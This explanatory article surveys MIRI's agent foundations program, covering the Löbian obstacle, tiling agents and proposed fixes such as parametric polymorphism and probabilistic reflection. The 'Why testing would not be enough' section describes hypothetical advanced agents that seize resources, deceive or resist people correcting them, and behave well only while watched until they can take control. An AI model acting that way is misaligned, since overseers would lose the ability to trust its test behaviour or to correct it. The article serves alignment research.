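# The agent foundations research program: attempts to prove that advanced AI agents will behave as intended

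## What the program set out to build

Agent foundations is a program of mathematical research into AI agents, meaning systems that choose actions based on their beliefs and goals. Its researchers wanted a theory good enough to justify confidence in how a very advanced agent would behave, even after it had rewritten its own code or built its own replacement. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, led the program from about 2013 until 2024, when its agent foundations team ended. The program produced mostly definitions and theorems about idealised agents.

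The program grew out of the writings of Eliezer Yudkowsky. His *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (2001), published by the Singularity Institute (later renamed MIRI), described design features that he thought would make an AI benevolent. In 2008 he posted a comic-strip proof, *The Cartoon Guide to Löb’s Theorem*, and remarked in brackets that the theorem might be an issue for AIs that modify themselves. By October 2013, according to Open Philanthropy's published notes, *conversation about MIRI strategy* (2013), he planned to gather people who could map out the theoretical problems ahead, raise the money to pay them, and hold research workshops. Soares and Fallenstein (2014) turned this plan into a list of problems in *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*. The paper was originally titled *Aligning Superintelligence with Human Interests*, but MIRI renamed it in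 2016 to distinguish it from a second agenda, on machine learning (*Our new technical research agenda overview*).

### Agents and expected utility

The standard mathematical agent has beliefs, which take the form of probabilities, and a utility function, which gives every possible outcome a number. A higher number means that the agent prefers that outcome. (Nothing in the definition requires the agent to feel anything.) To choose, the agent works out the expected utility of each action $a$ open to it,

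$$EU(a) = \sum_{o} P(o \mid a)\, U(o),$$

where $P(o \mid a)$ is the probability of outcome $o$ if the agent does $a$, and $U(o)$ is the utility of that outcome. It then takes the action with the highest total. Suppose a delivery robot gives utility 10 to arriving on time, 8 to arriving slightly late and 0 to getting stuck. The motorway offers a 90% chance of arriving on time and a 10% chance of getting stuck, so its expected utility is 9. The back road always gets the robot there slightly late, for a sure 8. The robot takes the motorway. If the chance of getting stuck rose to 30%, the motorway would be worth 7 and the robot would take the back road.

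Soares and Fallenstein point out that this recipe is incomplete. It does not specify which possible worlds the outcomes should come from when the agent is itself part of the world, or what "if the agent does $a$" means for a deterministic program that will in fact do something else. It also does not specify what probability an agent should give to a fact that follows from what it knows but that it has not had time to work out, or how it should judge a plan whose main step is to switch on a machine smarter than itself. Most of the research program consists of attempts to fill these gaps.

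### Why testing would not be enough

The blanks matter because a capable agent might do harm even with a utility function that looks almost harmless. Nearly any goal is easier to reach with more resources. Soares and Fallenstein therefore argue that a superintelligent agent, even one that doesn't value power for its own sake, would by default have incentives to take resources that people are using, and to deceive or resist people who tried to change it.

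The agenda uses an experiment with a much simpler system to illustrate why testing an advanced AI before using it may not be enough. In 2002 Jon Bird and Paul Layzell used a genetic algorithm, a program that breeds and selects designs, to produce an oscillating circuit. One design oscillated by using the tracks on its circuit board as a makeshift radio and amplifying signals from nearby computers. In a 2015 essay for MIRI, Soares pointed out that this would have disappointed anyone who wanted a circuit that worked on other boards in other rooms. He added that testing the algorithm on a simulated board with every feature that seemed relevant would have shown no sign of the problem, because nobody would have thought to simulate radio reception.

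A smarter search can find more such shortcuts. A smarter agent may also have a reason to behave well while people are watching. Soares and Fallenstein expect that punishing an agent for trying to seize control would only teach it to placate its programmers until it could succeed. Good test results would then be weak evidence of how the agent would behave later.

A proof alone would not have guarded against the radio, because a theorem about a circuit board in a world without radio waves omits the same thing as a simulation without them. The anecdote supports including the agent's surroundings in the mathematics at least as strongly as it supports using mathematics at all, and the program attempted both.

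### Three demands

Where testing does not justify confidence in an agent, the agenda's requirements can be summarized fairly well as three demands: the agent's behaviour must be predictable, its important properties must be open to proof, and those properties must survive repeated self-modification. This summary is an interpretation. Soares and Fallenstein divide the work differently, under the headings "highly reliable agent designs", "error-tolerant agent designs" and "value specification", which only partly overlap with these demands.

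Highly reliable agent designs would produce an agent that dependably pursues whatever goals it has, including in situations its programmers never imagined. Four of the agenda's six research topics fall into this category. Three of them, realistic world-models, decision theory and logical uncertainty (uncertainty about what follows from things one already knows), bear mainly on predictability. The fourth, reasoning about smarter successors, is equivalent to the demand for lasting properties.

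Error tolerance assumes that the designers will get something wrong, and requires the agent to let them fix it without manipulating or resisting them. In terms of the three demands, researchers would very much like to prove that an agent has this property and to see its successors keep it.

Value specification, the problem of giving an agent good goals, fits the scheme worst, because an agent could meet all three demands while reliably pursuing terrible goals. Soares and Fallenstein knew this, and reserved the word "aligned" for a system that reliably pursues *beneficial* goals. They put most of their effort into reliability because they found the most workable questions there.

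The agenda asks for a "formal understanding" of why a system should behave well, which is broader than a proof. It predicts that practical agents will do most of their reasoning with probabilities and reserve something like formal verification for critical steps, much as engineers use formal logic for autopilot software.

Rewriting oneself is such a step. People seem more likely to build a moderately intelligent system that improves itself than to write a superintelligent one directly, and the result would then depend on how well the early system judges its own changes. Even if each rewrite had an independent 99.9% chance of preserving some safety property, the property would have only about a 37% chance of surviving a thousand rewrites. Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025) still work on this demand in *Understanding Trust*, using the program's term "tiles". A property tiles if agents that have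 it maintain it over time, like one tile repeating across a floor.

### Predicting an agent smarter than its maker

People may be able to predict what a machine will try to achieve even if it outthinks them and they can't predict each of its actions. The stock example is Deep Blue, the IBM program that beat the chess champion Garry Kasparov. Its programmers gave up the ability to foresee each of its moves when they built it. If they had kept that ability, they could have played those moves themselves and been as good as Deep Blue. They still knew that it would try to win, and as they made it stronger, they could be more confident of the result but less sure of its next move.

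Arbital's *Vingean uncertainty*, an entry in an online reference work on mathematics and AI alignment, illustrates the point with an imaginary chess opponent called RandomBlue. RandomBlue picks its moves at random, using the probabilities you would assign to Deep Blue's possible moves in each position. Your predictions for any single turn are therefore the same for both players, yet you expect to lose to Deep Blue and beat RandomBlue. An odd move by Deep Blue also suggests that it has seen something you missed, whereas an odd move by RandomBlue is probably just a bad move. So you know more about Deep Blue than your guesses about its moves can express. That knowledge comes from knowing how Deep Blue chooses its moves, and the program sought this kind of predictability.

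In 2013, Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff named the underlying rule the Vingean principle, after the science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge, who had found that he could not write a convincing character far more intelligent than himself. The principle holds that an agent must be able to trust a smarter successor without working out in advance what that successor will do. If the agent could work it all out, the successor would not be smarter. An exception is a game as simple as noughts and crosses, where everyone can know the best move and a smarter player cannot improve on it. The principle also applies only to reasoners with limited time, since a person with unlimited time could run Deep Blue's code by hand.

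According to Arbital's *Vinge's Principle*, an agent has to approve its successor's design without knowing exactly what the successor will sense, think or do, so in the mathematics the successor's actions may appear only inside quantifiers ("for every" and "there exists"). The agent may establish that every action the successor takes will be one the successor has first shown to be safe, but it may not rely on a list of those actions. Soares and Fallenstein compare a military drone, which existing methods of program verification could hold to certain rules of engagement, with an artificial general that has to run a whole war. Nobody can list what the general will do, so trust in it has to rest on how it reasons.

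### Chess before there were chess programs

The agenda also uses chess to explain how such understanding comes about. In 1836 Edgar Allan Poe wrote an essay on the Mechanical Turk, a touring machine that supposedly played chess. Poe knew of Charles Babbage's calculating machine, and reasoned that each step in a calculation necessarily follows from the one before, whereas no move in chess does. He concluded that no machine could play. The Turk was indeed a hoax, but Poe was wrong about what machines could do. In 1950 Claude Shannon described how a computer could play perfectly, given enough time. It would lay out every legal move and every reply, through to the end of every possible game, then work backwards from the finished games to see which moves force a win. No computer can build the whole tree of possible games, but the tree defines what a good move is, and practical programs approximate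 it. Soares counts forty-six years from Shannon's paper to Deep Blue.

Soares and Fallenstein wanted to do for intelligent action in general what Shannon had done for chess. They use "formal understanding" to mean knowing precisely what problem a system is supposed to solve and precisely why that system should be expected to solve it. The program began with the first part, since work on the second has to wait until there is a system to examine.

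In his essay for MIRI, Soares proposed finding places where the first part was missing by asking what we would still be unable to do if the task were far easier. His example was a computer the size of Jupiter with the simple goal of filling the universe with as much diamond as possible. He argued that nobody could write the program. We know roughly how to search by brute force for models that predict the computer's sensory data, but such models are black boxes, and the program would have to find the carbon atoms inside one to count the diamond. More computing power does not help with that, because an idea is missing, as the game tree was for Poe.

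The comparison with chess favors the program, because chess has fixed rules and everybody agreed on what counted as winning long before Shannon. Acting well in the world may not have an equally tidy ideal solution. Soares and Fallenstein also concede that practice has often come before theory. They claim only that certain theoretical insights should come first where mistakes can kill people.

That still leaves far too many possible problems, so Soares and Fallenstein applied four tests to choose among them. A problem had to be tractable, meaning concrete enough for immediate progress. It had to be uncrowded, so they left out program verification, which they thought crucial but which many people were already working on. It had to be focused, so that a solution would help make AI safe in particular, rather than just more capable. Finally, it had to be something that people could not safely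 hand over to AI systems. An AI system good at engineering could improve computer vision even if its own vision started out poor, but people would not ask a system with incentives to deceive its programmers to find a way to remove those incentives.

The program's researchers had the most trouble with the test of focus. They acknowledged that decision theory and logical uncertainty sound to some people like general AI research, and that progress there might make intelligent systems easier to build. They argued that people can build a powerful system out of poorly understood tricks but are unlikely to align it that way, so the theory is more necessary for safety than for capability.

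### Proof, and what a system can prove about itself

Much of the program's mathematics comes from logic. Patrick LaVictoire briefly explained why in a paper that MIRI announced in *New report* (2015). He wrote that a theorem from 1955 illustrates the basic kind of self-reference that arises when an algorithm considers its own output as part of the universe. Four ideas are enough to follow what comes later.

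A *formal proof* is a finite list of sentences, each of which is either an axiom or follows from earlier sentences by a fixed rule. A machine can check it line by line. *Peano arithmetic* (PA) is a standard set of axioms for the whole numbers. It starts from zero and the operation "add one", written with a dash, so that 1 is $0'$ and 2 is $0''$. Two of its axioms are $x + 0 = x$ and $x + y' = (x + y)'$, which give a two-step proof that 1 + 1 = 2: $0' + 0' = (0' + 0)' = 0''$. PA also has axioms for multiplication and for induction, the rule that if a statement is true of zero, and is true of $x'$ whenever it is true of $x$, then it is true of every number. Sentences, proofs and computer programs can be coded as numbers, so PA can express claims such as "this program eventually stops" or "PA proves this sentence".

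*Gödel's second incompleteness theorem* states that no consistent formal system with enough arithmetic in it can prove its own consistency. (A system is consistent if it never proves both a sentence and its negation.) Peano arithmetic (PA) can express the sentence "PA does not prove that 0 = 1". If PA is consistent, that sentence is true, but PA cannot prove it. This is no reason to doubt PA. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gödel's Incompleteness Theorems* explains, the theorem only limits what can be proved within a system, and mathematicians may have good arguments for the system's consistency from outside it. Wolfgang Schwarz observes in his textbook *Logic, Computability, and Incompleteness* that a proof within the system wouldn't reassure anyone anyway, because an inconsistent system proves everything, including its own consistency. The theorem becomes a problem when an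 agent has to prove that its successor's system is consistent, because an agent that reasons in PA cannot do this for a successor that reasons in PA or in anything stronger.

*Löb's theorem* is about trust in single conclusions. One would like Peano arithmetic (PA) to prove, for every sentence $S$, that if PA proves $S$ then $S$ is true. Martin Löb showed in 1955 that if PA proves this about a sentence, then PA already proves the sentence itself. For example, if PA could prove "if PA proves that 2 + 2 = 5, then 2 + 2 = 5", it would also prove 2 + 2 = 5. So if PA is consistent, it cannot prove even this innocent-looking statement about its own reliability. Arbital's *Löb's theorem* describes the result as a problem of self-trust.

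The problem is a practical one for a self-modifying agent. Soares and Fallenstein wanted such an agent to be able to reason that its successor thinks much as it does, that its own thinking is sound, and that the successor's thinking is therefore sound too. An agent that accepts nothing without proof cannot establish that its own thinking is sound, a difficulty the program calls the Löbian obstacle.

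## Why an agent that relies on proof cannot fully trust its successor

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff named the Löbian obstacle in a 2013 paper, *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI, and the Löbian Obstacle*. They studied an agent simple enough that the obstacle can be shown in five lines of logic. The agent acts in a deterministic world, has a goal $G$, and reasons in a theory $T$, such as Peano arithmetic plus some true axioms about the agent's surroundings. It takes an action only when $T$ proves that the action leads to $G$. One of its possible actions is to build another agent.

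Yudkowsky conceded that realistic AI systems would not work like this when he announced the paper in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI (OPFAI #2)* (2013). He wanted something like proof because testing each new version on a set of problems always leaves some risk, and small risks add up over many rewrites. A proof from true axioms adds no risk, however many rewrites follow. He also expected early self-modification to happen inside a computer chip, where events are predictable enough for proofs to apply.

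### The missing step

$\Box\varphi$ means "$T$ proves $\varphi$". The agent's rule is to take action $a$ only if $\Box(a \to G)$, where $a$ inside the brackets means the statement that the agent takes that action.

Suppose this agent, the parent, considers building a child with the same theory, the same goal and the same rule. The child will be faster, or will have sensors that the parent lacks, so the parent cannot list the child's actions in advance. It has to argue about all of them at once:

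1. Whatever action $b$ the child takes, $T$ proves that $b$ leads to $G$. In symbols, $b \to \Box(b \to G)$.
2. If $T$ proves that $b$ leads to $G$, then $b$ does lead to $G$. In symbols, $\Box(b \to G) \to (b \to G)$.
3. So whatever action $b$ the child takes, $b$ leads to $G$.
4. The child will take some action.
5. So building the child leads to $G$.

The parent can establish lines 1 and 4 by reading the child's code, and line 5 is the proof that the parent's own rule requires. But the parent cannot justify line 2, because it may use only what $T$ proves, and line 2 is a claim about $T$ itself. Most people would take that step without noticing it, since they already believe that $T$ is reliable. LessWrong's wiki entry *tiling agents* describes trust between such agents as a formal proof that the successor's conclusions will be true, and that proof fails at line 2.

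By Löb's theorem, $T$ proves line 2 for an action $b$ only if $T$ already proves that $b$ leads to $G$. The parent could therefore vouch only for those of the child's actions that it could have approved itself, which defeats the purpose of building a smarter child. Worse, if $T$ proved line 2 for every action, it would also prove that every action leads to $G$, and the agent's rule would permit any action.

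### Deriving Löb's theorem

The derivation uses three facts about proof in any theory at least as strong as Peano arithmetic:

- D1: if $T$ proves $\varphi$, then $T$ proves $\Box\varphi$. (A proof is something a machine can check, and $T$ can reproduce the check.)
- D2: $T$ proves $\Box(\varphi \to \psi) \to (\Box\varphi \to \Box\psi)$. (Putting two proofs together gives a proof.)
- D3: $T$ proves $\Box\varphi \to \Box\Box\varphi$. (This is D1 again, proved inside $T$.)

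It also needs a self-referential sentence. For any sentence $\varphi$, Gödel's coding of sentences as numbers lets us construct a sentence $L$ that $T$ proves equivalent to "if $T$ proves $L$, then $\varphi$".

Now assume that $T$ proves $\Box\varphi \to \varphi$. Then $T$ proves each of these lines:

1. $L \to (\Box L \to \varphi)$, from the construction of $L$.
2. $\Box(L \to (\Box L \to \varphi))$, from line 1 by D1.
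3. $\Box L \to \Box(\Box L \to \varphi)$, from line 2 by D2.
4. $\Box L \to (\Box\Box L \to \Box\varphi)$, from line 3 by D2.
5. $\Box L \to \Box\Box L$, which is D3.
6. $\Box L \to \Box\varphi$, from lines 4 and 5.
7. $\Box L \to \varphi$, from line 6 and the assumption.
8. $L$, because line 7 is what $L$ is equivalent to.
9. $\Box L$, from line 8 by D1.
10. $\varphi$, from lines 7 and 9.

The assumption enters only at line 7. Everything before that holds in any case and does no harm.

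Let $\varphi$ be the statement that pressing a certain red button leads to $G$. Nobody has shown that $\varphi$ is true, and the button may well blow up the building. An engineer who wants the agent to trust its own reasoning adds the seemingly harmless axiom that if $T$ (with this axiom included) proves $\varphi$, then $\varphi$ is true. The agent can then prove $\varphi$ in ten lines, so its rule allows it to press the button.

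A repair that Yudkowsky and Herreshoff considered fails in the same way. Their agent accepts an action if the action leads to $G$, or if $T$ proves that the action passes this same test. This was meant to ensure that any chain of such proofs ends at a real proof of safety. But it follows trivially from the definition that any action that provably passes the test does pass it. Löb's theorem then gives a proof that every action passes, safe or not.

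### How many generations a parent can approve

A theory can establish that whatever a weaker theory proves is true. Let $T_0$ be the original theory, and let $T_1$ be $T_0$ plus the assumption that whatever $T_0$ proves is true. $T_1$ proves that $T_0$ is consistent, and it proves line 2 of the parent's argument for any child that reasons in $T_0$. Adding the same assumption about $T_1$ gives $T_2$, and so on. No theory in the chain establishes that whatever it proves itself is true, so Löb's theorem does not rule out this construction.

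If the designers start with an agent that uses $T_3$, it can approve a child that uses $T_2$, which can approve a grandchild that uses $T_1$, which can approve a great-grandchild that uses $T_0$. The great-grandchild cannot approve a successor, because the chain contains no lower theory that $T_0$ can show to be trustworthy. An agent that starts at $T_n$ can therefore have $n$ generations of descendants. Starting at $T_{1{,}000{,}000}$ allows a million generations, but the number remaining still falls by one each time.

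An infinite starting level doesn't help. Let $T_\omega$ combine all the finite levels. A parent that uses $T_\omega$ can vouch for a child at any finite level, but it has to pick one, and each later generation must use a lower one, so the levels eventually run out. Starting at an infinite number beyond $\omega$ (a larger ordinal) doesn't help either, because any decreasing sequence of ordinals ends after finitely many steps.

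The descendants also get worse at mathematics. The standard example is a game in which a player chops heads off a hydra that grows new ones by a fixed rule. The player eventually wins with any strategy. Peano arithmetic proves this for hydras of any given height, but it does not prove the general statement covering all heights. The next theory up does, because it proves that Peano arithmetic has a proof for each height and that those proofs are reliable. If an agent using this stronger theory gives its child only Peano arithmetic so that it can trust the child, the child can no longer prove the general statement. Weakening each child's theory is therefore a poor routine method for a program meant to produce ever smarter successors.

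### Sequences that never run out

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff found two ways to continue a line of successors forever without their logic weakening below a fixed level. In both, each agent can trust the next but lacks some information about how long that trust will last.

One construction reverses the chain, so that $T_0$ proves that $T_1$ is sound, $T_1$ proves that $T_2$ is sound, and so on without end. The plain form of this construction is inconsistent. The theories differ only in their numbering, so $T_0$ can show that adding one to every index turns any of its own proofs into a proof in $T_1$. Since $T_0$ proves that $T_1$ is sound, it also proves its own soundness, and by Löb's theorem any such theory is inconsistent.

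The repair is to attach a condition to each link. $T_n$ asserts that $T_{n+1}$ can be trusted if the number $n$ does not encode a proof of a contradiction in ZF, a standard set of axioms for set theory that is much stronger than Peano arithmetic. A routine calculation can check this condition for any particular $n$, and if ZF is consistent, the condition always holds. But $T_0$ cannot prove that it holds for *every* $n$, since that would amount to proving ZF consistent. $T_0$ therefore cannot carry out the conversion that made the plain version fail.

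The drawback is that $T_0$ proves that ZF contains a contradiction. $T_0$ can prove that if the condition held for every $n$, the conversion would succeed and $T_0$ would be inconsistent. From this it proves that the condition fails for some $n$, that is, that ZF is inconsistent. Almost no mathematician believes this, and it would be better not to build an advanced AI around a belief that is almost certainly false.

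In a related construction, the consistency waterfall, each theory in the endless sequence proves only that the next is consistent. This is enough for some goals. Suppose the goal is that a certain valve never opens, and the child's theory proves that a plan keeps it shut. If the valve opened anyway, that would be a definite event at a definite time, so the child's theory could prove that it happened and would then contradict itself. So if the theory is consistent, the valve stays shut. Logicians call statements like this one $\Pi_1$, meaning that they assert that every case passes some mechanical check. *Tiling agents with transfinite parametric polymorphism*, a post on extending these methods, notes that the waterfall supports trust only for $\Pi_1$ goals. A goal such as curing a disease some day does not have that form.

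The other construction of Yudkowsky and Herreshoff, parametric polymorphism, keeps a single theory for all generations. They add to $T$ a new symbol $\kappa$, which stands for some whole number that the theory does not specify, and the axiom

$$\kappa > 0 \;\to\; \big(\Box_\kappa\, \varphi(\kappa) \to \varphi(\kappa - 1)\big)$$

for every statement $\varphi$. Here $\Box_\kappa$ means provability in the enlarged theory itself. So if $\kappa$ is positive, whatever the theory proves is true once $\kappa$ has dropped by one. The theory cannot prove that $\kappa$ is positive, and this keeps Löb's theorem from applying. From outside we can see that $\kappa$ may be as large as we like. The axiom is trivially true when $\kappa = 0$. If the whole theory is true with $\kappa = n$, then everything it proves is true with $\kappa = n$, which is just what the axiom requires when $\kappa = n+1$.

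An agent can use this if its goal has the form "nothing goes wrong for the next $\kappa$ steps". The child acts only on a proof that nothing will go wrong for $\kappa$ steps after it takes over. The parent can conclude that nothing will go wrong for $\kappa - 1$ of those steps, and the step it takes to build the child brings the total to $\kappa$. The child can then do the same with a child of its own, in the same theory and with no loss of mathematical strength.

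It is unclear what it would mean for an agent to believe in $\kappa$, and goals have to be divided into slices of time. According to the post on transfinite polymorphism, a stronger version with infinite ordinals can handle goals such as "do this eventually, but you may put off choosing the deadline". Some goals are still difficult to express, which the post connects to the procrastination paradox. Suppose the goal is that somebody eventually presses a button. A limit on trust between generations is partly a safeguard here, because an agent that fully trusted its successors could leave the job to a child that acts only on a proof that the button will eventually be pressed. The child could reason the same way about its own child, and so on forever, and nobody would ever press the button.

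### Acting on something weaker than truth

The mathematician Nik Weaver attended a MIRI workshop on the subject in December 2013 and published his own treatment that month, *Paradoxes of Rational Agency and Formal Systems That Verify Their Own Soundness* (Weaver 2013). It starts with a machine that may perform some action once it has verified a sentence $A$. The machine builds an assistant that only looks for proofs, which is a milder case than building a child that acts for itself. The assistant reports that it has proved $A$. The machine knows that the assistant reasons exactly as it does, yet it cannot act on the report. It has to fetch the proof and check every line, although it knows how the check will turn out. Weaver explained in an interview for MIRI, *Nik Weaver on Paradoxes of Rational Agency* (Muehlhauser 2014), that he calls such cases paradoxes because they are so counterintuitive,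 though they are not outright contradictions.

Weaver shows that letting the machine act on "$T$ proves $A$" as well as on $A$ does not go far enough. The machine might prove "either $A$, or $T$ proves $A$" without being able to prove either half, and then neither rule lets it act. It might also need a statement about all numbers, and be able to prove that $T$ has a proof for each number separately but not the general statement. The consistency of $T$ is an example. $T$ can prove that, for every number, it has a proof that this number does not encode a proof of $0 = 1$. If the number encodes no such proof, a routine check confirms it. If it does encode one, $T$ is inconsistent and proves everything. But a consistent $T$ cannot rule out the second case, so it cannot prove that no number encodes such a proof.

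Weaver's solution adds the notion of an *assertible* sentence, roughly one that has a perfect rational justification. His axioms allow the step from $A$ to "$A$ is assertible" but omit the reverse step, and they do not assume that every sentence is either assertible or not. Omitting both avoids the contradiction that either would produce when applied to a sentence equivalent to its own non-assertibility.

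The resulting system proves that all of its own theorems are assertible. An agent that uses it follows one extra rule, which lets "$A$ is assertible" license any action that $A$ would license. The agent can then act on the assistant's report, and the rule also handles the awkward "either/or" and "for every number" cases. Weaver also proves that if the original theory is sound, meaning that its axioms are true, his system never proves a false sentence of arithmetic or proves that one is assertible.

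The agent is therefore right to act as it does, but it cannot prove that this is true in the ordinary sense. We know the agent is right from Weaver's theorem, which assumes the soundness that the agent could not establish. That may be good enough for an engineer who is willing to vouch for the original axioms.

The case of a child that acts for itself is harder, because the parent has to approve all of the child's future judgements at once. Weaver's answer resembles parametric polymorphism. He gives the agents an endless series of unspecified numbers $\kappa_1, \kappa_2, \kappa_3, \ldots$, each one larger than the next by one. To act, the parent must prove that its action makes a particular statement true. The statement is that the goal will be achieved, prefixed by "it is assertible that" $\kappa_1$ times. The child must prove the same statement with $\kappa_2$ repetitions. The child's standard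 looks slightly stricter because it has one fewer repetition, so the parent can accept it, but the two standards are much the same because none of the numbers has a definite value. Weaver called the system "admittedly nonstandard" and doubted that the problem of delegated action, as Yudkowsky and Herreshoff had posed it, has any standard solution.

Ahrenbach (2024), in *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents*, addresses a different part of the derivation. He examines the logics that philosophers and game theorists use for knowledge and belief, in which the box means "the agent knows" or "the agent believes". D3 then becomes positive introspection: if the agent believes something, it believes that it believes it. Any such logic with D1, D2, D3 and self-referential sentences yields Löb's theorem, and it becomes inconsistent if it also requires the agent never to believe a contradiction. Ahrenbach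 finds that the standard logics of knowledge and of belief, along with two others, are inconsistent in this way. In the standard logic of knowledge, which has an axiom that everything the agent knows is true, the agent ends up knowing every sentence.

Ahrenbach proposes two replacement logics without positive introspection. Their agents hold a belief only if, as far as they can tell, it might amount to knowledge, but they need not believe that they hold it. This blocks Löb's theorem, but self-reference is still unsafe because both logics keep the axiom that whatever the agent knows is true and the rule that the agent knows every theorem. Take a sentence $D$ that is equivalent to "the agent does not know $D$". If the agent knew $D$, then $D$ would be true, and the agent would not know it. So the agent does not know $D$. This proves $D$, so the agent knows $D$, which is a contradiction. Logicians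 call this the knower paradox, and it does not depend on positive introspection. Ahrenbach's logics are consistent as long as they have no sentence like $D$, but he insists that a logic for human-like agents must allow self-reference.

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's agent could not simply drop D3 either, because its beliefs are whatever $T$ proves, and for such an agent D3 is a fact about arithmetic.

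### Probabilities about one's own probabilities

An agent that is never quite certain of anything has another way out. In the spring of 2013 four researchers, Paul Christiano, Yudkowsky, Herreshoff and Mihály Bárász, circulated a draft on assigning probabilities to sentences that may themselves mention those probabilities. MIRI's *Early draft of naturalistic reflection paper* (2013) described the result as a loophole in a theorem of Alfred Tarski. Tarski had shown in the 1930s that a reasonably expressive language cannot contain its own definition of truth, because "this sentence is not true" would then lead to a contradiction. Christiano and his colleagues replaced truth with a probability $P$ and asked only that the agent know its own probabilities to within any margin of error, however small:

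$$a < P(\varphi) < b \;\;\Rightarrow\;\; P\big(a < P(\ulcorner \varphi \urcorner) < b\big) = 1$$

for every sentence $\varphi$ and all fractions $a$ and $b$. The corner marks show that the inner $P$ is a symbol in the agent's own language, applied to the code number of $\varphi$. If the agent gives a sentence probability 0.7, it must be certain that its probability for that sentence lies between 0.69 and 0.71, and between 0.699 and 0.701, and so on. It need not be certain that the figure is exactly 0.7.

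That small gap is enough to avoid the liar paradox. Let $S$ be a sentence equivalent to "my probability for $S$ is less than 1". If the agent's probability for $S$ were less than 1, the formula would make the agent certain of that fact, and therefore certain of $S$, which is a contradiction. So its probability for $S$ is exactly 1. The agent is therefore certain that its probability for $S$ is less than 1, which is false. But it is also certain that the probability is above 0.999, and above any other fraction short of 1, so its error is smaller than any positive fraction.

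The same example shows why Löb's derivation does not carry over. If we read the box as "has probability 1", then D3 would require an agent that is certain of $S$ to be certain that it is certain, and this agent is certain of the opposite. With a lower threshold D2 fails as well. If I am 99% sure of $\varphi$ and 99% sure that $\varphi$ implies $\psi$, I may be only 98% sure of $\psi$. Stuart Armstrong remarked in 2013 that the obstacle does not apply to agents that reason with probabilities. As Demski and colleagues point out, he did not turn the remark into a positive result about successors. (Their own 2025 paper sketches some, for agents that maximize expected utility.)

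Yudkowsky wrote in *Reflection in Probabilistic Logic* that Christiano had brought the main idea behind the 2013 result to a week-long MIRI workshop, where the group worked on it together. The result had a serious practical gap because its proof uses a fixed-point theorem, which establishes that suitable probabilities exist but gives no method for computing them. Logical induction later provided probabilities that a program could compute.

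Even with good probabilities, a parent has no obvious rule for approving a child. New information never invalidates a proof, so if an untrusted part of an agent searches for proofs and a trusted part checks them, the worst the searcher can do is withhold a proof, and then the agent does nothing. New information can change an expected utility, however, so withholding it can lead the agent to act badly. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff imagine an agent that accepts any bet worth at least \$20 on average. It would accept a bet on a fair coin that pays \$50 for heads and \$10 for tails, which is worth \$30 on average. If the coin has already come up tails, the bet is worth only \$10, and an untrusted searcher with that information could trick the agent into accepting by withholding it. They avoided the problem by making the child observe every uncertain quantity before it acts, which removes most of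 the reason for using probabilities. They left finding a proper rule as an open problem.

### Whether to demand a proof with every change

Some researchers thought the obstacle came from the way MIRI had set up the problem. The sharpest exchange was between Jacob Steinhardt, a graduate student who had worked on program verification, and Benja Fallenstein of MIRI, in the comments on a LessWrong post, *the inefficiency of theoretical discovery*. Steinhardt proposed that an agent should refuse any modification that did not come with a proof that it was safe. This would rule out changes that are safe but not provably so, but he didn't think that mattered much, because the agent could choose changes that were easy to reason about. For instance, it might divide the possible states of the world into a finite number of regions and work out which regions could lead to which. A computer can always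 answer questions about a finite system of that kind. Engineers had used such methods with great success on fairly complex software.

Fallenstein replied that this was "the obvious strategy" from which MIRI had started. Someone verifying a program can show that a loop must end because a counter goes down by one each time round. But nobody can reason like that about the millionth successor, which an agent far smarter than us will have designed on principles we don't know. The only argument available is that each agent in the series builds only safe agents, because a safe agent built it. Steinhardt relied on that argument when he assumed that his own agent would stay safe, since he took it for granted that a change with a proof of safety is safe. The agent needs to make the same inference from proof to safety about its successors, and that inference is line 2.

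Another commenter in the discussion gave a concrete example. A robot arm in a box bakes cakes, and the box also contains a red button that kills a puppy. A safety module vetoes any plan with a real chance of pressing the button. The robot is now allowed to rewrite its own code, and it proposes replacing a slow sorting routine with a faster one. It seems the module should be able to approve this change.

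The module could approve a faster sorting routine if it had a special rule for changes that provably leave the robot's behaviour the same. If it has to prove from scratch that the puppy will be safe afterwards, it has difficulty even with this change, because the puppy's future depends on plans the module will approve later, and the module cannot prove that its own approvals are reliable. So the commenter was right that a sensible design would allow a good deal of self-improvement. But the special rule does not cover a planner that thinks of better plans, which is the kind of change that makes a successor smarter.

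Steinhardt's deeper objection was that people reason about their own future conduct, and about each other's, without running into Löb's theorem. Fallenstein agreed, but doubted that ordinary human reasoning is reliable enough. Fallenstein's example was a copy of Steinhardt's brain, running on a computer, that tries to make itself superintelligent through billions of small changes while keeping its values. Fallenstein expected it either to end up with different values or to give up on most of the changes for lack of confidence. Steinhardt thought that some form of reasoning closer to the human kind probably avoids the theorem and is still safe enough. Christiano took a position between them. He said that the post had overstated the importance of his own result on probabilities, but that nobody yet had a formal framework for the thought "my decisions are good because my beliefs correspond to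 reality", and that if people can think this, something about it is worth understanding.

I find Fallenstein's narrower point convincing: Steinhardt's proposal runs into the obstacle once the proof has to cover successors whose design the agent cannot inspect. The mathematics has no bearing on whether anybody will build an agent that depends on such proofs. One critic of Yudkowsky's announcement made a broader version of this complaint. He suggested that a self-improving AI could equally well resemble the Chinese economy or a chess program that adjusts its own weights, and that with so many possible models, the chance that any one of them would prove relevant was tiny. Yudkowsky answered that a precise model lets people state precisely what it can't do, and that the paper's account of what goes wrong with probabilities was already progress of that sort.

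### Leaving one part of the agent alone

One possible response is to limit what the agent may rewrite. Weaver suggests that a machine might build successors that only think and never act, which turns them back into theorem-proving assistants. For a machine that modifies itself, this could mean restricting which parts of its code it may rewrite. A commenter on the tiling announcement sketched a similar design, with fixed procedures for thinking and deciding and a store of beliefs that can change. He noted a weakness in this design, which is that the goal is in the fixed part but only makes sense in terms of the changeable beliefs.

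Yudkowsky and Herreshoff describe a rule that makes the idea work in theory by treating actions in the outside world differently from changes to the agent's own code. An outside action needs a proof that it leads to $G$. A change to the code needs only a proof that the agent will keep obeying this two-part rule afterwards. The agent can check this by inspecting the new code, so it never has to infer that a statement is true because $T$ proves it, and the argument no longer needs line 2. Unlike the self-referential test, the rule doesn't approve everything, because each outside action still needs its own proof.

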